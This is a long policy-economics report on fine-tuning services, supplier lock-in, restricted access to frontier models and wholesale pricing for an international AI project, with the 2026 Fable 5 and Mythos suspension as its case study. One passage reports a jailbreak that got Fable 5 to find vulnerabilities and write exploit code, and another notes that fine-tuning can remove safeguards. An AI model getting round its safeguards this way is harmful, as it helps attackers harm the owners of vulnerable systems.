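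In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces several answers to each request, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so the customer doesn't need to supply written answers. The grader can be a program, a comparison with a known result, or another AI model that follows a marking scheme. Google Cloud, which sells access to Gemini, lets customers combine up to 16 scoring rules, and finds that a few dozen to a few hundred requests are often enough. A firm that turns questions into database queries might give a weight of 0.8 to correct figures and 0.2 to speed, with each score between −1 and 1. A correct but slow query would then score 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Writing the grader is the hard part, because training encourages whatever the grader rewards, including answers that only look right.

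Changing all of a large model's weights for every customer would be expensive. Many services instead train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original model alone. The usual method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, represents the change to each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables, *B* and *A*. Thinking Machines' *Merge into a HuggingFace Model* gives the formula for combining them with the original:

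*W*(merged) = *W*(base) + (*B* × *A*) × (alpha / rank)

The rank is the width of the thin tables, and alpha is a scaling factor. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, *B* and *A* together contain 131,072, less than 1% of that total. An adapter is a list of corrections to one particular model, so adding it to a different model's weights would produce nonsense.

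### What the customer gets

When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, it told customers that their tuned models "remain entirely under your control" (OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024)). But the customer receives only a name to put in API requests. Nobody else can use the tuned model, but the customer cannot copy it or run it elsewhere. Training was cheap. At $25 per million tokens, three passes over a thousand examples of a thousand tokens each would have cost $75.

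Google also runs tuned models on its own servers. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, using a tuned version of a recent Gemini model costs 1.5 times as much as using the original. Tuning can shorten the instructions a firm sends with each request, but at that price it saves money only if the shorter request would cost over a third less on the original model. A firm can save more by tuning a small model to replace a large one.

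Amazon offers reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. The feature first supported Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning* (2025)) and later added open-weight models from OpenAI and Alibaba (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026)). Another service, Nova Forge, goes further by letting companies mix their own data into a Nova model's training, VentureBeat reported. But WorkOS, a software company, notes that customers do not get the weights and can run the resulting model only on Bedrock.

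Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, gives customers of its Tinker service much more freedom. They write the training procedure on their own computers, and Thinking Machines' chips do the calculations, as the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* explains. They can then download the adapter, merge it with the openly available base model and run the result anywhere. If Tinker closed, they would keep their models and could tune them with other tools.

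Tinker's disadvantage is that its models are weaker. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released the weights of its own model, Inkling. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's admission that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Although Inkling is American, it depended partly on a Chinese model. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Inkling's final training phase used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

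| Service | Models that customers can tune | Where the result runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mainly GPT-4.1, for existing customers until January 2027 | OpenAI's servers |
| Google | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite with a grader | Google's servers |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova | Amazon's servers |
| Tinker | Open-weight models such as Inkling and Qwen | Anywhere |

### Why OpenAI is closing its service

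OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026. It next planned to exclude existing customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days (Sawers 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The remaining customers can train new versions until 6 January 2027 (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*). Tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on.

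OpenAI told developers that its newer models follow instructions so well that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". This is plausible for simple tasks such as keeping to a format. But the newest models that OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists for fine-tuning date from April 2025, while the same guide recommends GPT-5.6 for new work. Customers therefore had to choose between tuning an old model and using a new one untuned, which would have reduced demand for tuning anyway. Cost may also have influenced OpenAI's decision to wind down fine-tuning. Vipra and Korinek (2023) note in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that each tuned version adds a cost of its own, and a customer in the OpenAI forum discussion *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected a shortage of computing power.

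Google's customers have had trouble with retirements too. In April 2026 one was using a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down in June, in a live product. The customer could not tune any of the newer Gemini 3 models on examples (*When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*). By May Google had postponed the shutdown until at least October. Google Cloud normally blocks new access, including for tuning, one month before it retires a model, and ends all access on the retirement date.

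Microsoft, which also runs OpenAI's models, has been more accommodating. It supports tuned models after their base models are retired, and in February 2026 it gave current customers more time to train GPT-4o (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). The project's treaty could similarly protect customers by allowing a second, secure host to keep running old tuned models.

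### Does a tuned model stay ahead of the next general one?

The best-known cautionary example is BloombergGPT, a finance model that Bloomberg trained from scratch. Bloomberg announced it in March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. On questions about companies' financial reports, GPT-4 later scored about 76%, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT.

Fine-tuned models have also lost their lead quickly. In August 2024 Cosine's programming assistant, a tuned GPT-4o, scored 43.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while OpenAI's best result with the ordinary GPT-4o was 33.2%. About nine weeks later, Anthropic's general-purpose Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49%. The systems used different scaffolding, so tuning was not the only reason for the differences.

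OpenAI ran a closer comparison in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It gave its o1 model extra training in programming and added hand-designed procedures for choosing among many candidate solutions. The specialised system scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, near the middle of the human field. OpenAI's next general model, o3, scored about 396 on the same problems without those procedures, enough for a gold medal. On Codeforces, a competitive programming site, o1 was rated 1,673, the specialised system 2,214 and o3 2,724, so o3 improved on the specialised system by almost as much as that system had improved on o1. However, o3 had also trained extensively on programming. A general model's developer can take over a speciality by training the model on it, if the developer thinks the market is large enough.

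Amazon advertises an average accuracy gain of 66% from reinforcement fine-tuning. A relative gain of that size would raise a score from 30% to about 50%. But Amazon compares tuned models with their own base models, so the figure does not show whether they would beat a newer general model.

Harvey abandoned one legal model when general models beat it, then reported beating newer general models with Tenet. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from companies promoting their own work, but a lead in quality seems to last about one generation of models unless the firm tunes again. A cost advantage can last longer, because a small tuned model may still sort invoices more cheaply long after a larger model can do it better.

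### What carries over to a new base model

The adapter is useless on a new base model, but the firm can reuse most of the work behind it. Private examples remain usable, although the new model may already do what they teach. A good grader is probably worth more, because the firm can use it to train the next model and to compare suppliers. Its evaluation set, the cases it tests models on, stays useful in the same way until every model passes, and then the firm has to add harder cases from its customers' work.

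Connections to customers' records and approval procedures also survive a change of model, and they make customers less likely to leave. The firm's instructions and scaffolding are less likely to keep working. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) argues that developers increasingly train models to work in their own products, which makes the models less adaptable to other companies' software. A new model could therefore score better on public tests and still work worse in the firm's product. The project would have less reason to train its model this way if it sold no products of its own.

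Laurie Voss of Arize, a company that monitors AI systems, told Sawers that a few firms such as Cursor and Cognition are training models more than ever, while most others now improve the software around the model. Firms that work on the surrounding software could move to a new version of the project's model fairly easily, but those that train models would need either released weights or a tuning service that kept up with each new version.

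### How experience ties a firm to one supplier

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a developer that supplies one application company, the deployer, over two periods. A rival developer arrives in the second period. The deployer's profit in the first is

(*θ* − *w*)*Q* − *cQ*²/(1 + *η*)

The deployer puts effort *Q* into adapting the model, which also determines how much people use the product. For each unit of use, the deployer earns *θ* and pays the developer a licence fee *w*. The cost of adaptation depends on its difficulty, *c*, and on the model's openness, *η*, which covers documentation, tuning tools and access to weights. The most profitable effort is *Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*)/(2*c*), so a higher fee leads to less adaptation.

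In the second period, the deployer's experience with the first model makes that model cheaper to adapt again. The saving depends on *kQ*₁, where *Q*₁ is the first period's effort and *k* is the strength of learning. But the developer's disclosure in the first period, *η*₁, also makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. The two developers then charge the same low fee and are equally open, so the deployer stays with the first developer if *kQ*₁ is at least *η*₁.

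The developer has three possible strategies. In "Harvest" it charges a high fee, opens the model fully and lets the deployer leave. In "Defend" it keeps the high fee but discloses less, to make leaving harder. In "Dominate" it charges a low fee at first, so that the deployer gains experience and stays.

The table applies the formulas to one of Xu and colleagues' examples, with *θ* = 5, *c* = 1, possible fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. The last column shows the case without the rival, in which the developer charges the high fee in both periods.

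| *k* | Strategy | First fee | First openness | Deployer's total profit | Profit if no rival arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 35.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 19.0 | 10.3 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 40.5 | 10.9 |

The rival helps the deployer even in the last two rows, where the deployer never switches, because the threat of switching keeps the second fee low. A monopolist would choose full openness in all three cases, since it has no competitor that its disclosures could help. The project would therefore have a commercial reason to provide good tuning tools, though security might outweigh that reason. But in this example, the project would have no reason to cut its fee.

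Xu and colleagues also warn of an "openness trap". If the law requires full openness, a developer that would have chosen Dominate may stop trying to keep the customer and raise its first fee. In this example, the rule lowers total welfare only when *k* is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range they consider. At *k* = 0.25, the rule raises total welfare but cuts the deployer's profit from 40.5 to 35.5. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience also helps it adapt the rival's model.

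The model assumes that both developers' AI models are equally capable, so it cannot show whether a better general model would make a firm's tuning obsolete. It also assumes that the deployer chooses its effort to maximize immediate profit. A real firm might spend more on graders and other work that it could reuse with another supplier.

### When merging with the supplier helps

If the developer and deployer merge, the internal licence fee disappears and the combined firm invests more in adaptation, but in Xu and colleagues' main case it must keep using its own model. With the same example values, the merger raises the companies' joint profit when *k* is above about 0.12 and benefits consumers when *k* is above about 0.17. When *k* is 0.10, the merger lowers joint profit from 43.4 to 41.0 because the deployer must use its owner's model even though the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

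A partial merger that leaves the deployer free to use other models avoids some of this loss. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor has worked this way so far, since Cursor's editor still offers Claude and OpenAI's models.

A deployer that merged with the project would not lose access to a rival frontier model, because none would exist. A merger might therefore look attractive to both sides. But the economic model includes only one application company, so it leaves out the harm to competitors that would have to buy from the owner of a rival product.

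### Safety limits that would still leave a business

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, because it changes the same weights that make the model refuse dangerous requests. A malicious customer could do this deliberately, but training on harmless examples can also do it by accident. The project would have more reason to worry than today's developers, since its models would be more capable. If read strictly, Forethought's requirement that nobody can realistically make a secure model unsafe could rule out fine-tuning altogether.

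If the project allowed tuning only on its own servers, firms couldn't move their tuned models elsewhere, but most could still build products. OpenAI and Google already offer tuning this way. The project could test each tuned version, monitor its use and withdraw it if something went wrong. It could also restrict tuning to smaller models, which would suit firms that mainly want lower costs but not those that need the most capable models.

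Screening customers' data would be a minor inconvenience for a company that processes invoices, but it could seriously hinder one working in biology or computer security, where legitimate examples may resemble dangerous ones. The project would also see its customers' most valuable data. OpenAI promises not to use such data to train other models. The project's customers would need the same promise, and a ban on the project sharing their data with contractors that sell competing products.

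Screening would be less effective for reinforcement fine-tuning, because the model's answers do not exist until training begins. The project would have to inspect the grader and test the finished model. OpenAI already runs automated safety tests on tuned models continuously. These tests need not delay a customer much, but a long manual review would. If the project released a new base model every six months and took six weeks to approve each tuned version, customers could use a version based on the newest model for at most 20 weeks out of 26. The treaty could set a deadline for these reviews, with more time for uses the project identified in advance as dangerous.

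## Fable 5 and Mythos, where access was restricted for security

Reviewing tuned models might delay a firm by weeks, but a security order can cut off its access to the underlying model within hours, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked much cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to withhold both from foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

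### An order without reasons

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and said the requirement would last "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

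The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. LBC reported that customers who bought the models through Amazon's cloud service also lost access, because Anthropic asked Amazon to revoke it for "all users in all regions".

Lutnick cited laws on exporting civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but he did not explain the danger. The Commerce Department fairly often sends companies private letters requiring licences for sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented.

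Only Anthropic has given a detailed account of why access was restricted. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then repeated the work on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

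Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and argued that applying the same standard would halt all new frontier releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, though more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter that the model was not uniquely dangerous. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with Anthropic for hours to cooperate. The government disclosed no specific threat, so outsiders could not tell whether it knew of a more serious problem.

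### The terms of Fable's return

The two sides settled the matter privately. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the talks, which helped reduce friction. Customers' access therefore depended partly on who negotiated.

On 26 June Lutnick released Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list of institutions "at any time" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, though Anthropic agreed to keep Mythos 5 within approved American organisations for the time being.

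By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so the product that makers of coding tools got back was slightly worse than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. The Atlantic Council objects that a private deal like this gives the next company no guidance.

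### What customers lost in nineteen days

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have depended on it heavily. They could also fall back on Opus 4.8, which stayed available, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted. The reported effects are mostly frustration and changed plans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity and technology companies. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* reports that Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, called Fable transformative for his company and said that losing it had persuaded him to take open models more seriously.

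A customer that sued Anthropic for its losses would probably have struggled to win, because commercial contracts often excuse a supplier that stops deliveries to obey the law.

The number of firms that switched is harder to determine. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55% of tokens in January to 33% by June. Most of that fall must have come before the order, and PYMNTS also mentions the rising cost of closed models. OpenRouter's customers are unusually ready to switch because the service is designed for switching between models.

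OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, was less useful as a substitute than usual. On the day Lutnick partly released Mythos, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved. Rival developers could replace Anthropic when it cut off Windsurf, but they offer little protection against a government that has power over all of them. Firms could still download GLM-5.2, a capable Chinese model that neither its maker nor Washington could easily withdraw. That option may not last, as Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects that China will not want models as capable as Mythos to be open either.

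Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament, said Europe could not keep building on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight. At the G7 summit that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA, a think tank, warns that the US government could then grant or withdraw that access at will.

### Who may use Mythos

Anthropic was already restricting access to the model before the government intervened. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, while other customers could buy only weaker models such as Opus 4.7. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix important software before attackers had similar tools. The danger was real enough, since in one test Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for a known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic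 releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar scheme for its cybersecurity models.

In June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to roughly 200 partners, including energy, water and healthcare organisations (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). It chose organisations that met its security criteria and whose software would cause catastrophic harm if an attacker compromised it. They came from more than fifteen countries, all reportedly close to the United States (Tech Newsday, *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*).

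Access to the current version, Mythos 5.2, is much wider. Life scientists can apply through one verification programme and security professionals through another, which has three tiers. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
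| Red Team | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants prove their identity, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for the top tier. Glasswing members could move into that tier without new approval for the models current at the time, so being chosen early gave them an advantage later. A testing firm less than a year old needs a credential in its own name to get Red Team access, such as a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability.

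An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access among the grounds for refusal. Two equally careful security firms could therefore get different answers because of where they are based. A refused applicant can try again after seven days. Anthropic may withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies.

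Approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A downstream firm needs separate approval for each service or product it sells. Its staff may use Mythos to produce a security report for a client, and it may sell a defensive tool whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It cannot yet sell a product that lets customers give Mythos instructions.

These limits make sense because a customer who receives only a patch has little chance to steer the model towards an attack. But Anthropic started with its own product. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), its vulnerability scanner, Claude Security, began using Mythos 5 on 21 August, while partners' tools were "coming soon". In October Anthropic was not yet taking general applications from firms that wanted to sell such tools, but by December it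 was. The delay gave Anthropic's scanner a head start, but it does not prove favouritism, because checking outsiders' products takes time.

### Measuring the gap between tiers

Besanson, whose model of worse service for rivals explained when a supplier gains from discrimination, adds two measures for a supplier that keeps its best model from most customers. The tier gap is

*τ* = (*Q*(best) − *Q*(general)) / *Q*(best)

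where each *Q* is a model's score on some chosen test. The second measure, *κ*, is the share of paying customers who cannot use the best model. If the supplier also sells applications, its gain from shutting out rivals rises with *τ* as long as some customers are excluded, and with *κ* as long as there is a gap.

For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts *τ* at 0.25 to 0.40 and *κ* at 0.95. Their product is 0.24 to 0.38, above the 0.2 at which Besanson would want a regulator to look more closely. The figure for *κ* is too low, because Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers and even 200 partners would leave over 99.9% of them excluded. Correcting it raises the product only slightly.

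A gap of that size is hard for an application firm to make up. Suppose partners get a model service of quality 0.8 and *τ* is 0.3, so everyone else gets 0.56. If the model accounts for three-quarters of a product's quality, an excluded firm has to improve its own part of the product by 0.72 to match a partner's product.

However, the gap depends heavily on the kind of work. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again the same model with different safeguards. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores of 74.6% and 75.3%, a *τ* of less than 0.01. On a test of rediscovering known software vulnerabilities, Mythos scores 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scores 81.3% with its safeguards off, a *τ* of about 0.09. Ordinary customers use Opus with the safeguards on, so their gap is probably larger. Without access to Mythos, a firm that tests networks for weaknesses may lose its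 main tool, while one that drafts contracts loses almost nothing.

### When restriction is a safety measure

Excluding customers can still be right if it prevents enough harm. Besanson calls the expected damage from unrestricted release *E* and the fraction that a restriction prevents *G*. The formula in the appendix adds the damage that remains to social welfare, evidently by mistake. With the sign corrected, a restriction is worthwhile when

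*E* × *G* > the market's loss from the restriction

Suppose unrestricted release would cause $10 billion of damage and restricting access costs customers and competitors $2 billion. If the restriction prevents 60% of the damage, or $6 billion, it is clearly worth having. If attackers can do most of the same things with another model, the restriction might prevent only 10%, or $1 billion, which is less than it costs. Besanson treats a *G* near zero as the sign that a restriction presented as a safety measure is really foreclosure.

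If Anthropic's tests were right, *G* was close to zero for the jailbreak that Amazon found, because attackers could have used many other models. The government could reasonably reply that it was worried about jailbreaks nobody had found yet, but that worry would apply to OpenAI's and Google's models as well.

A regulator cannot observe *G* directly, so Besanson would presume that a restriction is legitimate if the supplier does three things: publishes its purpose in advance, admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and sets out the technical conditions for wider release. Besanson thinks Glasswing met all three in April, partly because Google and Microsoft were among the partners. These are good tests of whether a supplier is favouring its friends, but passing them is weaker evidence that a restriction prevents harm, since a supplier could do so while withholding something attackers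 already had. The supplier should therefore also have to publish a comparison with publicly available models, much as Anthropic did for the Amazon report.

### The Atlantic Council's rules for suspension

The Atlantic Council proposes that the US Commerce Department publish its criteria for restricting a model already in use, including what separates a fixable bug from an emergency. The department would also publish how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Technical details could stay classified. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body, would review the evidence, and the export-control office could act only on the center's written finding.

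Before issuing an emergency order, the government would need a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm". Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would lapse after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

The 30-day limit would have weakened the government's bargaining position, since Anthropic could have waited for the order to lapse. It would not have brought Fable 5 back any sooner, because the suspension lasted nineteen days. The written finding would have mattered more, because published reasons could have confirmed or dispelled the suspicion that the government was singling Anthropic out. Just Security reports speculation to that effect, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

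The proposals' requirement of ongoing harm would make the government wait for an attack to begin, which is too late if a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The proposals also protect the developer much more than its customers, who would get no hearing of their own even if the order put them out of business.

### When members disagree about a customer's country

The same rules would be harder to apply in a project with several owners. According to Semafor, US officials worried in June that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. South Korea would be a founding member of Forethought's project, so it could object if the United States wanted the project to cut off a company like that.

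Public criteria would help only if the members had agreed beforehand which links to China count, such as a certain share of Chinese ownership or Chinese equipment in the network. Otherwise each member would apply its own law. Forethought's draft includes penalties for countries that lose their "good standing", but no test for a suspect company in a member country.

A written finding might rest on secret evidence, such as American intelligence from an agent whom Washington would not reveal to Seoul. Congressional committees can read classified findings, but the project would have no legislature that all its members trusted. A small panel of reviewers with security clearance, from several member countries, could read the evidence within 48 hours and tell everyone whether it supported the finding. Some governments would refuse to share evidence even with the panel. For those cases, the treaty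 would have to say that evidence nobody else has seen can justify a short suspension but not a renewal.

A time limit on suspensions would matter more in the project than in the United States, where one administration both issues an order and decides whether to renew it. The project's members would have to agree on a renewal. If they deadlocked, the Korean company would regain access when a 30-day suspension expired, whereas a suspension with no time limit would stay in force.

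The voting rule would determine whether the limit had any effect. If members voted by shareholding and a simple majority was enough, the United States could renew every suspension alone with its 52% stake. A fairer rule would give each founder one vote and exclude the accuser and the customer's country. A two-thirds majority of the remaining seven founders would require five votes.

Letting any single founder suspend a customer indefinitely would be worse. If each of the nine had a 3% chance of objecting to a particular firm in a given year, independently of the others, the firm would have a 24% chance of losing access that year. Allies often share suspicions, which would lower the risk, but few investors would accept even half of it.

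### Could a firm build on access that can be suspended?

An access right that nobody could suspend would be unsafe. A thief with a hospital's password could use its account to attack other hospitals, and requiring a hearing before suspension would give him days to do it. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The project's models would be more capable than Fable 5, so the project would have to be able to suspend access within minutes and on incomplete evidence.

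A right that the project could suspend indefinitely and without giving reasons would be nearly worthless to an investor. Suppose a business earns a steady profit *π* each year, investors want an annual return *r*, and the business has a chance *h* each year of losing access for good. The business is then worth roughly *π*/(*r* + *h*). If *r* is 10%, it is worth ten years' profit with no risk of losing access, but only five with a 10% annual risk.

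A suspension with a fixed end date is much easier to bear than an open-ended one. A company whose costs fell along with its sales would lose about 8% of its annual profit in a 30-day suspension, though one with high fixed costs or impatient customers could lose far more. Explaining the reasons for suspensions also helps, because a company that knows why others lost access can reduce its own risk, for instance by turning away a customer it has doubts about.

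Safety and investment only partly conflict here, because safety mostly requires that suspensions start quickly, while investment mostly requires a limit on how long they last. The treaty could let the project suspend a customer immediately on a credible risk of grave harm, require a written finding within two days, and restore access after 30 days unless other members voted to renew the suspension. It could also make the project compensate customers for suspensions that the panel found unjustified, which would give officials a reason to check the evidence before suspending anyone.

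Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it did not know who its users were. To suspend only some customers, the project would have to verify its customers' identities and countries in advance. Downstream firms would probably have to verify their own users too, which would be a burden for an app with millions of them.

The treaty could reduce the remaining risk by entitling a suspended firm to an older or more restricted model, unless that model was also dangerous. Firms that lost Fable 5 still had Opus 4.8. With such a fallback, a suspended firm would lose only the difference in capability between the two models for its own kind of work. A firm that sorts invoices might lose almost nothing, but a security company could still lose most of what it sells.

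## A worked wholesale price for the project's model

Once a downstream firm had secure access to the model, its profit would depend largely on the wholesale price. The example below applies the pricing rules from the telephone cases to an AI model. The numbers are invented, but most are close to what developers charge and spend today.

Suppose the project spends $30 billion a year on research, training and staff, however much it sells. It sells 10^16 tokens a year and spends $1 per million tokens to serve them. Spread over ten billion batches of a million tokens, the fixed costs add $3 per million, so the average cost is $4 per million tokens.

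A downstream firm charges $40 a month per seat, meaning one user's subscription. Each seat uses 6 million tokens a month, and the firm spends another $12 per seat on staff, sales and support. If the project charges *w* dollars per million tokens, the firm's monthly profit per seat is

40 − 12 − 6*w* = 28 − 6*w*

If every customer were like this one, the project would supply about 139 million seats.

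### From marginal cost to a margin squeeze

The last column assumes that the project sells the same number of tokens at every price.

| Price per million tokens | Basis | Firm's model bill per seat | Firm's profit per seat | Project's annual surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | Marginal cost | $6 | $22 | −$30 billion |
| $4 | Average cost | $24 | $4 | 0 |
| $4.67 | Efficient component price | $28 | 0 | $6.7 billion |
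| $5 | None | $30 | −$2 | $10 billion |

The efficient component price is what remains of the $40 after $12 of retailing costs, divided by 6 million tokens.

The average-cost price is only 67 cents below the price at which the firm earns nothing. If the project's accountants moved $6.7 billion of military research into its commercial costs, the average cost would rise to $4.67 and the firm's profit would disappear. The project's customers would therefore need an outside auditor to catch errors like those in BT's accounts.

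At a wholesale price of $5, the firm loses $2 a seat. If the project sells the same product for $40 and also spends $12 a seat on retailing, this is a margin squeeze, because the project's own retail division would lose $2 a seat too if it had to pay $5. But the project spends only $6 a seat on serving the tokens, so after retailing costs, each seat it sells contributes $22 to its fixed costs. European law would probably treat the squeeze as an abuse, but American law probably would not.

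The project could also squeeze the firm without raising the wholesale price. If it kept charging $4 but cut the price of its own product to $35, the firm would have to match the cut and would lose $1 a seat. A rule on wholesale prices would therefore need a second rule that kept the project's retail price at $36 or more, to cover the $24 model bill and $12 of other costs.

### When every seat uses twice as many tokens

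Suppose each seat starts using 12 million tokens a month, while customers still pay $40. Gross margin here counts only the model bill as a direct cost.

| | Before | Use doubles, price stays at $4 | All customers' use doubles, price falls to $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model bill per seat | $24 | $48 | $30 |
| Gross margin | 40% | −20% | 25% |
| Profit after other costs | $4 | −$20 | −$2 |

If only this firm's use doubles, the project's average cost hardly changes, and the firm has to solve the problem itself by limiting use, charging for it, or moving some of the work to a cheaper model. If every customer's use doubles, the project spreads its $30 billion over twice as many tokens, and the average cost falls to $2.50.

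Even then the firm loses $2 a seat, because its gross margin is only 25% and its other costs are 30% of revenue. The project's fixed costs still come to $18 a seat, but serving the seat now costs $12 instead of $6. The firm would have to charge $46 a seat to earn its old profit of $4.

The date of the price revision matters because the firm loses an extra $18 a seat each month the old price stays in force. If use doubled in January and the regulator revised prices the following January, the firm would lose $240 a seat over the year, compared with $24 if the revision were immediate. The difference equals four and a half years of its original profit. Meanwhile, the project would collect $80 billion against costs of $50 billion without raising its price.

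The project could recalculate the price every quarter, using a published formula based on the number of tokens sold. It could also refund any overcharge, though a refund would come too late for a firm that had already closed.

But frequent revisions are dangerous when sales fall. If the project sold 18% fewer tokens, average cost would reach $4.67 and this firm would earn nothing. Some firms would then switch to smaller models, and the price would rise again because fewer firms would share the same fixed costs. Anthropic faces a similar risk. It has committed about $895 billion to future spending, mostly on computing (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The project's customers would have fewer places to go, but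 its treaty should still require price rises to take effect more slowly than price cuts and let member states cover the shortfall.

### A fixed fee and a low price per token

A two-part tariff would remove most of the delay. The project could charge $18 a month for each seat to cover its fixed costs, plus $1 per million tokens. The firm would pay $24 at first, as before. When use doubled, its bill would rise to $30 at once, with no wait for a regulator.

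The lower token price would also encourage worthwhile use. At $4 per million tokens, a firm has no reason to run a task worth $2 per million, even though serving it would cost the project only $1. At $1 per million, the firm would run the task.

But the project would have to decide who owes the fixed fee. A company selling a simple invoice tool at $10 a seat could not pay a fee of $18 a seat. Seat counts are also easy to manipulate, since several people can share a seat and an AI agent working overnight may not have one. A flat fee per company would be worse for newcomers. If 1,000 firms shared the $30 billion equally, each would owe $30 million a year, more than six times the revenue of a start-up with 10,000 seats at $40 a month.

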